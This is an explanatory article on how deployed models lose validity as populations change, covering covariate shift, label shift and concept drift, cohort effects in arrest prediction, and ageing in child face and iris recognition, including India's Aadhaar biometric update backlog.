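# How deployed AI models lose validity as the people they serve change

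## How a deployed model loses validity

A machine-learning model is a set of numerical parameters that developers fit to past examples and then use to classify or predict new cases. Banks use such models to estimate which borrowers will default, identity systems use them to match a face or an iris to a stored record, social platforms use them to filter abuse, and general-purpose AI assistants run on them. Developers normally test a model before release, on data from a particular period. Once the model is deployed, meaning in real use, its parameters stay fixed until somebody updates them. Meanwhile, its population changes. The population is the people, texts, files or requests that the model has to process in a given period. Children grow, borrowers lose their jobs, slang changes, and the writers of malicious software change their code. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied the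 resulting problems for decades, under names such as population drift, dataset shift, concept drift and model ageing.

### Validity as a claim with a date

Validity, a term from educational and psychological testing, is the degree to which evidence supports using a result for a stated purpose on a stated population. It is a property of a particular use of a test, so a mathematics exam may give good grounds for placing pupils in a course but poor grounds for judging their teachers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the idea to machine learning. It argues that a measured score supports a substantial conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that whoever draws the conclusion has to state those assumptions and look for evidence about them.

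For the plainest conclusion, from a test score to performance on new cases, the assumptions are well known. A tester runs the model f on n cases with known outcomes and averages a loss ℓ, which might be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

That average estimates the expected loss R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] on further cases from the same source. This works only if the test cases played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough. The expected loss also depends on when the cases arise, though the notation doesn't show this. A test on cases from 2024 estimates the expected loss under the 2024 distribution. Ten times as many cases from 2024 would make that estimate more precise but would add no information about 2026, unless there is reason to think the two years are alike.

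*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) treats this as a matter of external validity, meaning whether the evidence supporting a system extends to the populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which an institution will use it. The US standards agency NIST likewise ties validation to "a specific intended use or application". Validity decay is the loss of that support as the population moves away from the one tested, and it can happen without any fault in the model. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) described the pattern in consumer credit, where lenders updated their scoring rules every few months because the applicants had changed.

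### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Imagine a lender whose applicants come in equal numbers from two groups, salaried employees and the self-employed. In the year of the test 5% of the salaried default and 15% of the self-employed, which makes 10% overall, and the model predicts exactly those rates. Let x stand for what the lender knows about an applicant and y for the outcome, default or repayment. The joint distribution of the two splits into factors:

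p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the mix of applicants, and p(y|x) is the chance that an applicant of a given kind defaults. The table shows the lender in three different later years.

| | Self-employed share | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, self-employed | Default rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the test | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| After covariate shift | 80% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
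| After label shift | 52.3% | 9.5% | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| After concept drift | 50% | 12% | 8% | 10% |

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays put. An advertising campaign might bring in more self-employed applicants. Losses rise, yet every single prediction remains correct. (A real model would be less lucky: if it fitted the self-employed badly to begin with, it now makes that error more often.)

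For label shift, the other factorisation, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y), is more convenient. The frequency of each outcome changes, but the inputs typical of it do not. In the table, default becomes more common, but three in four defaulters are still self-employed, and the mix of repayers is also unchanged. Bayes' theorem then gives the new default rate for each group. In the standard medical example, from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model fitted in August to chest X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. The disease looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but it is far more common, so a patient with a given cough is now more likely to have pneumonia.

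Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct outcome. In the last row, a big employer has collapsed and a subsidy has supported small traders, so salaried applicants have become the riskier group. The mix of applicants and the overall default rate are the same as in the test year. A lender watching only those two figures would not notice that the model now ranks the groups in the wrong order.

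The categories in the table overlap. Label shift, like concept drift, changes p(y|x), as the rise from 5% to 9.5% shows. The distinction is still useful because, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, anyone who knows the new frequency of each outcome can correct the predictions under label shift with Bayes' theorem, whereas concept drift changes the relation in an unknown way. The meaning of "concept drift" also varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies the term to any change in the joint distribution, including covariate shift. Hand mentions its use for changes in the definition of the outcome, as when a lender starts to count four months of arrears as default instead of three.

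Actual loan books show a mix of these changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) says that covariate shift and concept drift can both occur in credit scoring, and gives sudden changes in the economy or loan policy as the common cause of concept drift. Pure label shift fits lending less well than medicine, because a disease produces its symptoms, while a borrower's circumstances come before the default. It still approximates a downturn that affects all borrowers alike.

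Data in tables, which is what lenders mostly have, are prone to concept drift for a further reason that *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) points out: they leave variables out. Let z be an applicant's savings, which the form does not ask about. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, z) p(z|x), summing over z.

If households run down their savings, p(z|x) changes, and applicants who gave the same answers on the form default more often. If the form had asked about savings, the same event would have counted as covariate shift. Whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed therefore depends partly on which inputs the model uses.

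### Ranking and risk

A model's predictions can have poor discrimination, poor calibration, or both. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

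Suppose a score predicts a 10% chance of default, and then every borrower's odds of default double. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, here 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. Doubled, they are 2 to 9, and the true probability is 2/11, or 18.2%. For a predicted probability p the general formula is

p′ = 2p / (1 + p)

so that a predicted 2% becomes 3.9% and a predicted 30% becomes 46.2%. The formula rises steadily with p, which means that no borrower overtakes another and the ranking stays exactly as it was. The label-shift row of the table is a case of this doubling. There the AUC does not move at all, because it compares a random defaulter with a random repayer and both groups look as they did before.

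Whether the model is still valid now depends on how the lender uses it. A lender who wants the safest thousand applicants can keep using the score, but one who uses it to set interest rates will see about 182 defaults, instead of the expected 100, among a thousand borrowers scored at 10%.

If the odds of the outcome double for every patient, adding the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to the log-odds of every prediction corrects the predictions for this change. Adding a constant doesn't fix some other calibration failures. *Perioperative risk scores*, a guide to surgical risk models, describes predictions that are too extreme, for instance close to 100% where 75% of patients have the complication and close to 0% where 25% do. No single constant can correct both, because the high predictions need to be lowered and the low ones raised.

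Hospital data suggest that a model's calibration often worsens before its discrimination. *Validation is not enough* reports this pattern across several clinical systems in use, where calibration also worsened further and the AUC stayed acceptable for extended periods. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* uses a Silesian registry of intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020 to distinguish "level drift", which a new baseline risk corrects, from "structural drift", in which the predictors' weights have changed. Fifteen of 37 adjusted associations with death differed significantly between eras. Even so, the fitted model kept its discrimination and needed only a shift in its baseline, apparently because the changes in individual weights partly cancelled out. Changed weights are therefore a reason to check a model, but they do not prove that it needs rebuilding.

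### Where the change comes from

Populations change in at least four ways. Individuals mature, as when a child no longer resembles their enrolment photograph. New cohorts (groups that share a starting date, such as a birth year) replace old ones. People of all ages change their behaviour or language, for instance when customers respond to prices or a recession. Opponents react to the model, as malware authors do when a detector starts to catch their files.

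The way data are measured can also change, and this can be mistaken for a change in the population. *Validation is not enough* found that loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and delayed data than with patient demographics. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches, began to severely overpredict flu after Google changed its search algorithm.

Telling maturing, replacement and general change apart is harder than it sounds, because age, calendar period and birth cohort obey an identity:

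age = period − birth year

Suppose that risk on some scale equals aA + bP + cC, where A is age, P the calendar year and C the birth year. Since A − P + C is always zero, an analyst can add any number k to a, subtract it from b and add it to c without changing any prediction. For example, a risk that rises by one point with each year of age fits the data exactly as well as a risk that rises by one point each calendar year and falls by one point with each later birth year. Collecting more records does not help because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out more generally, more observations of the same kind cannot distinguish between two accounts that predict the same observations. The data do reveal departures from straight lines, such as a jump in a single year, but an analyst needs an assumption from outside the data to separate the straight-line trends. That assumption affects the remedy.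 If arrests fell because conditions changed for everyone, a model's scores are too high for everybody, but if they fell because later generations were brought up differently, the scores may still be right for older people.

### Arrest prediction across Chicago birth cohorts

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, measured how a model trained on one birth cohort performs on a later one. Courts and social services use risk assessment instruments to predict outcomes such as arrest from a person's background and record. The team used data on 1,057 participants in a long-running study of Chicago children that began in the mid-1990s. They trained the models on an older cohort, born between 1979 and 1988. The younger cohort was born in the mid-1990s, 6 to 17 years after the people in the older one. The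 models predicted whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, and the team took the actual outcomes from Illinois records up to 2020.

A small logistic regression used six classic risk factors, including sex, race, self-control and family poverty. A larger one, fitted with a penalty against overfitting, used features selected from 35 describing the person, family and neighbourhood. Both were well calibrated on the older cohort, as expected, since it supplied the training data. On the younger cohort, the AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.669 for the small model but only from 0.730 to 0.712 for the large one. Calibration worsened far more. Regressing actual arrests on predicted probabilities, with a line through the origin, gave slopes of 0.53 for the small model and 0.64 for the large one, where 1 means agreement. Dividing 1 by each slope shows that the models overpredicted arrests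 by 89% and 56%, respectively.

The overprediction persisted when the team varied the analysis. Random forests, a more flexible method, gave similar results. Overprediction appeared in all three racial and ethnic groupings and among people with very low self-control. Adding a record of arrest at 17 or 18 reduced it, with slopes of 0.60 and 0.74, but did not remove it. Leaving out drug arrests, where police have much discretion, changed almost nothing.

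Unlike the Silesian model, these models could not be corrected with a new baseline alone. When the team refitted the small model to the younger cohort, the intercept dropped from −0.770 to −1.696, which by itself cuts the baseline odds by about 60%. Other coefficients changed too. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with fewer arrests in the older cohort (−0.498) but more in the younger one (+0.453), while the coefficients for sex and self-control barely changed. The risk rankings changed as a result. When old-cohort and new-cohort models each selected the riskiest quarter of the younger cohort, their selections overlapped by only 53% on average across eight combinations of method and features.

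The researchers use the term "cohort bias", but their design cannot separate the effect of growing up later from the effect of being young in a period with fewer arrests. They compared people at the same ages, so by the identity above, a later birth year always came with a later calendar period. The younger group was aged 17 to 24 after a long fall in Chicago arrests, and earlier work on the same data attributed the cohort differences in roughly equal parts to changed behaviour and changed policing. The distinction makes little difference to someone whom an outdated score has put in a high-risk tier, but it matters more for predicting the next error, because many of the arrest trends have since flattened or reversed and a model fitted to the low-arrest years could err in the other direction.

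The sample also represents the city's children in general, whereas courts mostly score people who have already been arrested, and the size of the error may differ for them. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, had already argued that errors in the level of risk matter more for policy than errors in ranking, because the social cost of crime depends on the level. Updates can also be slow. New York City's 2003 instrument for predicting who would miss a court date stayed in use without an update until 2020.

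### How common is decay?

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) was an early systematic attempt to measure how often models degrade over time. The team used 32 datasets from four industries: two weather series from Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They tested four standard types of model on each dataset, using ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. To imitate deployment, each simulation picked a random date, trained a model on the year before, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen number of days later. The team then divided the later mean squared error by the error at the time of training, so a result of 2 means the error doubled. They ran 20,000 of these simulations.

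The paper is best known for its 91% figure, which is the share of 128 pairs of model type and dataset (4 model types × 32 datasets) in which the researchers observed degradation. People often repeat it as the share of AI models that degrade, but none of the pairs was a deployed product, and 26 of the 32 datasets concern flights or stocks. The main text also sets no cut-off for how large or lasting a rise in error has to be. The figure supports the view that decay is common in forecasting tasks of this sort, but it cannot serve as a rate for AI systems at large.

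In some pairs, the error held steady for years. In others it rose gradually, or stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for about a year and then broke down, while ridge regression, trained and tested on the same data, remained accurate. Elsewhere the median error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad outcomes widened, which monitoring only averages would miss. Some errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, even for delays well under an hour in data with no visible season.

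Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. However, the expected loss of a fixed model depends only on the model and the joint distribution of inputs and targets, so it cannot change unless that distribution does. The researchers had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the target, but slow changes in the inputs or in their relation to the target could still have occurred. A safer reading is that models differ greatly in how sensitive they are to small drifts, and that a quick look at the data will not show which model is about to fail. Regular retraining is the obvious response, but it requires choosing how much history to train on. When the team cut a neural network's training history on the weather data from a year to three months, its errors became more seasonal and peaked higher, while a longer history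 includes more records that are already out of date.

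## Face recognition of growing children

The Chicago risk models lost validity because a later cohort replaced the one they were trained on. In face recognition of children, the individuals stay the same but grow. Border agencies, clinics, aid organisations and police looking for missing children have reason to compare a new photograph of a child with one that may be years old. To find out how long such comparisons keep working, researchers have photographed the same children repeatedly as they grew up.

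### How verification works

Verification means checking whether two photographs show the same person. It begins with enrolment, when a camera takes a reference photograph. Software finds and aligns the face, and a neural network turns the image into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. MagFace, an openly available face matcher used in most of the studies below, produces 512 numbers. Developers train these networks to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people.

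When the person returns, the same network converts a new photograph into a second list, b, and the software compares it with the stored list, a. A common measure is the cosine similarity

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The system accepts the person if the score s is at least as high as a threshold T.

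A face recognition system can make two kinds of error. A false match accepts two different people as one, and a false non-match rejects someone who is who they say they are. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. Grother (2026), in the NIST presentation *Face Recognition*, treats the choice of threshold as a security policy decision that the system's owner has to make.

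Testers usually fix the false match rate first. They compare many pairs of photographs of different people and pick a threshold that only a small share of those pairs reach, say 0.1%. They then measure the share of same-person pairs that reach it, which is the true accept rate, or 100% minus the false non-match rate. In the eight-year study of schoolchildren described below, MagFace with a threshold of 0.45 accepted 0.1% of different-person pairs and 95.5% of same-person pairs. Raising the threshold to 0.56 cut these rates to 0.01% and 82.3%.

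A match threshold chosen on adults can produce many more false matches among children, whose faces look more alike. Bahmani and Schuckers (2022), in *Face Recognition In Children*, cite a test of a commercial matcher on more than three million images of people under 17. At a threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.1% among adults, the rate for photographs taken three years apart was 1.3% among four-year-olds and 0.7% among six-year-olds.

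### Growth against a fixed threshold

After enrolment, the face keeps changing while the network, the template and the threshold stay fixed. Adults age mostly through changes in skin and soft tissue, but in children the skull itself grows unevenly, which alters the shape of the face. The network therefore turns a later photograph into a list of numbers further from the stored one, and the score drops.

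Bahmani and Schuckers estimated how fast. They used an early release of the Young Face Aging dataset, with 2,293 photographs of 231 children aged 3 to 14, taken at six-month intervals over three years. To these they fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average trend while allowing each child a starting level and slope of their own. For MagFace the average trend was roughly

score = 0.745 − 0.033t

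where t is the number of years since enrolment. For adults in a comparable collection of controlled photographs, it was 0.700 − 0.011t, a third as steep. The threshold for 0.1% false matches among the children was 0.453. At these rates the average child's score would reach it after (0.745 − 0.453)/0.033, or 8.8 years, and the average adult's after about 22. Both figures extrapolate well beyond the data, which covered three years for the children and five for the adults.

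Because scores vary, rejections start long before the average score reaches the threshold. A pair of photographs that would have scored only 0.55 initially, perhaps because the child had turned away slightly, drops to the threshold in about three years. A steady decline in scores therefore causes few rejections at first and many later, when the bulk of the scores reaches the threshold.

Whether this counts as concept drift depends on the system's inputs, as it did with the lender's missing question about savings. If the system uses only the score, the relation between score and identity has changed: a score just under the threshold suggests a stranger when the photographs are six months apart, but could easily come from the same child after seven years. If the system also used the elapsed time, that relation could stay the same and only the mix of time gaps would change, which is covariate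 shift. Such a system could apply a lower threshold to old templates, but it would then accept more strangers, because growth moves the scores of genuine pairs towards those of false ones. Adjusting a baseline cannot restore this lost discrimination.

### Eight years of the Young Face Aging study

*Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers, 2024) followed the children for longer. By November 2023 the dataset held 3,831 photographs of 330 children aged 3 to 18, who averaged six sessions each. The researchers took the photographs in local schools with the same kind of camera and indoor lighting, asked for neutral expressions, and discarded very blurred images and difficult poses. They used MagFace, which had done best on the earlier release, and kept the threshold at 0.45 throughout.

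The table gives the true accept rate by age at enrolment and time since enrolment, with the number of children in brackets.

| Age at enrolment | 0.5–2 years later | 2.5–4 years later | 4.5–6 years later | 6.5–8 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 97.8% (88) | 96.3% (65) | 86.7% (55) | 63.1% (20) |
| 5.5–7 | 97.9% (133) | 95.2% (82) | 85.9% (63) | 80.2% (43) |
| 7.5–9 | 98.3% (161) | 95.7% (99) | 85.7% (88) | 65.6% (51) |
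| 9.5–11 | 98.9% (141) | 95.4% (112) | 88.7% (89) | 75.5% (39) |
| 11.5–13 | 99.7% (114) | 95.8% (65) | 89.2% (41) | 72.2% (4) |
| Mean of the five groups | 98.5% | 95.7% | 87.2% | 71.3% |

The paper's summary lists the four means under gaps of two, four, six and eight years, but each mean covers a range of gaps. For example, the 71.3% mean includes photographs taken six and a half years after enrolment.

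Acceptance falls by 3, then 8, then 16 points, but faces need not change faster in later years for this to happen. Suppose that scores keep following the trend that Bahmani and Schuckers estimated and are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.105, a value chosen to fit. The expected acceptance at the midpoints of the four ranges is then 99.2%, 96.1%, 87.1% and 69.2%, close to what the team measured. An operator who extrapolated in a straight line from only the first four years of results would badly underestimate later rejections.

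Age at enrolment makes little difference up to six years. The groups diverge in the last column, and Singh and colleagues interpret this as a complex pattern in which children enrolled at 3–5 and 7.5–9 do worst and those enrolled at 5.5–7 do best. Their confidence intervals seem to support this interpretation, running from 60.2% to 66.1% for the youngest group and from 77.8% to 82.5% for the group aged 5.5–7.

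These intervals are too narrow, though. They all have nearly the width that 1,000 independent comparisons would give, whether the cell holds 161 children or 4. The interval for the cell with four children is 69.4% to 75.1%, about as narrow as for the cell with 20. Comparisons of the same child are not independent, because a child whose face has changed a lot will tend to fail repeatedly. On the harshest assumption, that all of a child's comparisons succeed or fail together, the margin is about 21 percentage points either way for the 20 children in the youngest group and about 12 for the 43 in the next. The two intervals then overlap substantially, and the rises and falls across ages may be chance.

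The evidence for a general decline is stronger. Acceptance drops at every step in all five groups, and the total fall of 27 points is larger than even these wide margins. The four-child cell makes up a fifth of the headline average but does not distort it, since the mean without that cell is 71.1%.

These figures may not apply to other systems or other children, because Singh and colleagues tested a single matcher and most of the children were white. They cite a study of Indian children in which a commercial system still accepted 99.0% of genuine pairs taken six years apart, and they suggest that the children's ethnicity or ages might explain the contrast with their own 87.2%. However, an earlier study of Indian children found much lower acceptance. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (Deb, Nain and Jain, 2017) combined two matchers on pictures of 919 children, many with scarves,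 caps or awkward poses, and found that acceptance fell from 90.2% after one year to 73.3% after three.

The choice of matcher alone can make a large difference. On identical photographs from the early release, Bahmani and Schuckers found that acceptance after three years was 94.9% with MagFace but 76.0% with FaceNet, an older model. A measured rate of decay is therefore specific to the matcher, image quality and children tested.

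### Infants and toddlers

Face recognition works poorly from the start for children under three. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers, 2026) tested FaceNet, MagFace and two other matchers at a false match rate of 0.1%. It used 630 images of 30 children, taken in seven sessions over about two years at a laboratory and a hospital. Parents held the youngest on their laps, and some children were crying.

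Within a single session, all four matchers accepted more than 90% of genuine pairs. When pictures from the first session were compared with pictures from the second, taken up to four months later, the best matcher, MagFace, accepted only 47.6%. Growth does not explain all of that drop, because pictures from the same session are sometimes near-duplicates taken moments apart, whereas a new visit brings a new pose, expression, background and mood. Results for the third session, four to eight months after the first, were similar to those for the second, which suggests that growth was not the main cause of the initial drop.

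The effect of growth is clearer in the later sessions. For children enrolled before six months of age, MagFace's acceptance rate fell from 30.7% in the first four months to 14.9% after 20 to 24 months. For those enrolled between two and a half and three years, it fell from 64.7% to 51.1%. The two groups lost similar amounts, 16 and 14 percentage points, but the babies' rate was so low to begin with that the loss halved it. The thirty children were split into six age groups, an average of five per group, so small differences between the groups are weak evidence.

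Newer technology has not obviously helped at this age. A 2016 study of 314 children under four, summarised in Deb and colleagues' paper on Indian children, found 47.9% acceptance after six months with a commercial matcher of the time. The comparison is rough because the children and photographs differed.

Hossain and colleagues also tried to make MagFace's output less sensitive to time. They used domain-adversarial training, in which an additional network learned to tell the children apart while making it hard to tell which session a picture came from. For the oldest group, acceptance after 20 to 24 months rose from 51.1% to 63.6%. The test used only the fifth of the children left out of training, about six children and presumably fewer in that age group. The 51.1% also matches the main result for the whole age group, so the two rates may not cover the same children. The improvement needs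 a larger test before anyone relies on it.

### Adults and teenagers

The decline is much slower in adults. *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging* (Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, 2017) analysed 147,784 police photographs of 18,007 repeat offenders aged 18 or over. With one leading commercial matcher, it estimated that the scores of 99% of people would stay above the threshold for 10.5 years, even at a strict false match rate of 0.01%. Across two such matchers and two police datasets, scores took 7.0 to 9.7 years to fall by one standard deviation, compared with 4.1 to 4.6 years in the study of Indian children.

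The mugshot study also shows how a better matcher delays errors. The previous version of the same commercial product kept 99% of people above the threshold for 6.5 years, four years less than the new version. Scores from the new version fell no more slowly, at 0.143 standard deviations a year against 0.136 for the old one. But the new version separated same-person scores from different-person scores better, which left more room for same-person scores to fall before they reached the threshold.

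NIST tested a harder task, searching a large database for a person instead of checking one claimed identity. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) enrolled the earliest photographs of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million newer ones, taken up to 18 years later. The most accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four. The report calls scheduled re-capture, as when a state renews passports, the only way to mitigate ageing. That is true of changes in the face itself, but the results show that replacing a mediocre algorithm can affect accuracy more than many years of ageing.

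As of June 2026, Grother still listed long-term ageing and children among the remaining sources of error, along with very poor images and injury. The presentation includes searches of a balanced database of 1.6 million border photographs, using 3.8 million pictures taken 10 to 15 years after enrolment. With a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, searches ten years after enrolment missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys enrolled as young teenagers. Recognition was best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60, and men were easier to recognise than women except in the teenage years. Some other algorithms did much better than Clearview's.

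Another chart in the presentation, for a Panasonic algorithm, shows miss rates rising only slowly between 10 and 15 years after enrolment. This fits with faces changing faster during growth than in adulthood. Someone enrolled at 13 has done most of their growing by 23 and then changes at an adult's pace, but the stored template still describes a 13-year-old. Most of the rise in miss rates therefore happens in the first years after enrolment, and it persists once the child has grown up.

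### Repair with synthetic faces

If a better matcher can postpone errors in adults, training on children's faces might do the same for children. In Deb and colleagues' study of Indian children, FaceNet, trained mainly on photographs of celebrities, accepted 43.9% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%. After further training on 3,294 images of other children, it accepted 57.7%.

Photographs of children are scarce and sensitive, so in *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, Hossain and Schuckers (2026) supplemented them with synthetic ones. They split the children in the Young Face Aging dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing, with no child in both groups. They trained an image generator on the training group and used it to produce a large pool of new faces. They discarded faces with visible defects and, to protect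 privacy, any that a commercial matcher scored as too similar to a real child, and kept 3,500. They then compared three versions of MagFace: the original, one tuned on the real training photographs, and one tuned on both real and synthetic photographs.

They reported the equal error rate (lower is better), which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent.

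| Months since enrolment | Original | Real and synthetic | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.18% | 0.07% | 1.11 |
| 12 | 1.45% | 0.37% | 1.08 |
| 18 | 1.67% | 0.58% | 1.09 |
| 24 | 1.82% | 0.71% | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.93% | 0.85% | 1.08 |
| 36 | 2.49% | 0.98% | 1.51 |

With real photographs alone, the rate went from 0.73% at six months to 1.83% at 36.

The repair lowered the model's error but did not slow its increase over the first 30 months, when the original's error rose by 0.75 points and the repaired model's by 0.78. Hossain and Schuckers describe the synthetic faces as a "longitudinal stabilizer", which suggests slower decay, but the only sign of this is at 36 months, and it appears because the original's error jumped after month 30. Over the full period, error rose by 1.31 points for the original, 1.10 with real photographs and 0.91 with synthetic ones added. In proportional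 terms, the repaired model deteriorated faster, since its error grew fourteenfold while the original's roughly doubled.

Lowering the error rate is still useful, because an operator with a fixed limit on errors could keep a template for longer. The repaired model made fewer errors at 36 months than the original did at six. Tuning on real photographs added about a year, since the tuned model's error at 36 months was within a hundredth of a point of the original's at 24.

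The proposed explanation is that synthetic images fill the gaps between the ages at which the real photographs were taken. The filtering makes this doubtful, because the researchers discarded faces that looked too much like a real child, and a picture of a training child at an in-between age should look like that child. A simpler possibility is that the network saw more variety among young faces and became better at telling children apart in general, which would lower the error by a similar amount at all time gaps. The experiment cannot settle this because it did not compare synthetic images with other ways of adding variety, such as altering the real photographs. Hossain and Schuckers list that comparison as future work, along with tests on other matchers and datasets.

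The test group was also small. It contained a fifth of the children, which is 46 in the dataset's three-year release or 66 in the later one, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. An error rate of 0.07% corresponds to about one wrong rejection in 1,400 genuine comparisons, so a single difficult child could change it severalfold. Each equal error rate assumes a threshold chosen for that time gap, whereas a deployed system normally keeps one threshold for everybody. The test stopped at 36 months, before the steep part of the decline that Singh and colleagues measured, so it is unknown whether the repaired model would stay accurate at the gaps where the original fails most.

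## Aadhaar's repeat enrolment and the evidence on children's irises

A better matcher lets an old template work for longer. The alternative is to take a new template. India does this on a fixed schedule in Aadhaar, its national identity system, which links a number to a person's face, fingerprints and irises.

### Updates at five and fifteen

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs Aadhaar under *The Aadhaar (Enrolment and Update) Regulations, 2016* (UIDAI, 2016). Enrolment staff photograph a child under five but take no fingerprints or iris scans. Instead, a parent or guardian confirms their own identity biometrically. At five the child gives ten fingerprints, scans of both irises and a new photograph, and gives all of these again at fifteen.

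The government waits because fingerprints and irises "are not mature" before age five, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI Urges Parents and Guardians to Update Children's Aadhaar Biometrics* (2025). This is doubtful for irises. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers, 2025) notes that iris texture forms largely before birth and that earlier researchers obtained accurate templates from toddlers. The difficulty was getting a usable picture of a child who moves and looks away.

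The "update" at five is therefore the first enrolment of a child's irises and fingerprints, and only the face has an older template to replace. The only compulsory renewal of the iris template comes at fifteen. Adults may update their documents every ten years, but the regulations schedule no further biometric update after fifteen.

If a child misses an update, the regulations allow two years' grace, until the child turns seven or seventeen. After that, UIDAI "shall" deactivate the child's Aadhaar number and suspend the services attached to it, although in its 2025 statement the ministry warned only that UIDAI "may" deactivate the number. UIDAI need not hold an inquiry or notify the family, but it must list the deactivation on its website. A late update reactivates the number. Before 2023, UIDAI also had to cancel any number that stayed deactivated for a year.

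The Government of Goa's *UIDAI Calls on Schools for Timely Aadhaar Mandatory Biometric Updates* (2025) warns that children without updated biometrics may have difficulty claiming welfare benefits or registering for national entrance examinations in medicine, engineering and other university subjects. The ministry says they may also have difficulty with school admissions and scholarships.

### The backlog

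According to the Goa statement, about 170 million updates were pending in September 2025. UIDAI's chief executive, Bhuvnesh Kumar, said in The Kashmir Monitor's *UIDAI to begin Aadhaar biometric updates for children via schools* that more than 70 million children had not updated their biometrics after turning five. The larger figure presumably also includes people who missed the update at fifteen.

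UIDAI responded by linking its records to the national school database so that schools could see which pupils were overdue. It also sent staff and equipment to the schools. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *One Crore Mandatory Biometric Updates (MBUs) for schoolchildren completed by UIDAI* (2026) reports 10 million updates in 83,000 schools in the first five months. Children completed another 13 million updates at ordinary Aadhaar centres over the same period. IANS's *UIDAI completes over 2 crore biometric updates for schoolchildren under Aadhaar drive* (2026) reports that updates in schools had passed 20 million by August 2026, across more than 156,000 schools.

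Twenty million is about 12% of the original backlog. At the pace of the first five months, schools and centres together would need about three years to complete 170 million updates, even if no more children turned five or fifteen in the meantime.

UIDAI also waived the 125-rupee fee for late updates for children aged 7 to 15 for a year from October 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI Waives Charges for Aadhaar Biometric Updates for Children Aged 7–15* (2025). Updates within the grace periods were already free. Punjabi Jagran's *ਬੱਚਿਆਂ ਦੇ ਆਧਾਰ ’ਤੇ ਵੱਡਾ ਅਪਡੇਟ* (2026) reports that UIDAI has since extended free updates for everyone aged 5 to 17 until 30 September 2027. When the extension came, 25 million children in the state of Uttar Pradesh alone still had updates pending, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

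All these statements give numbers of updates and schools, but none gives the share of old templates that had stopped working. That share is needed to judge whether ten years between iris scans is too long or too short.

### Nine years of iris scans

The longest study of this in irises is by Venkataswamy and colleagues, whose group scanned children in schools in Potsdam, New York, every six months from 2016 to 2024, with a break during the pandemic. The study covers 276 children who enrolled between the ages of 4 and 12, and 18,318 near-infrared images from one type of camera. The researchers used each child's first scans as templates and compared all later scans of the same eye with them. This gave 45,927 comparisons between scans taken six months to eight and a half years apart.

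The researchers ran the same images through two matchers. OpenIris, open-source software from the Worldcoin project, finds the edges of the pupil and iris, stretches the ring between them into a standard shape to allow for pupil size, and converts the texture into a string of ones and zeros. It then calculates the share of positions at which two strings differ, called the Hamming distance, and accepts the pair as a match if the distance is small enough. VeriEye, a commercial product, uses a proprietary method to produce a similarity score, where a higher score means a closer match.

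At thresholds giving about 0.1% false matches, VeriEye rejected 0.20% of genuine iris pairs on average, and OpenIris rejected 0.33%. At a similar false match rate, MagFace rejected 29% of genuine pairs of children's faces after six and a half to eight years.

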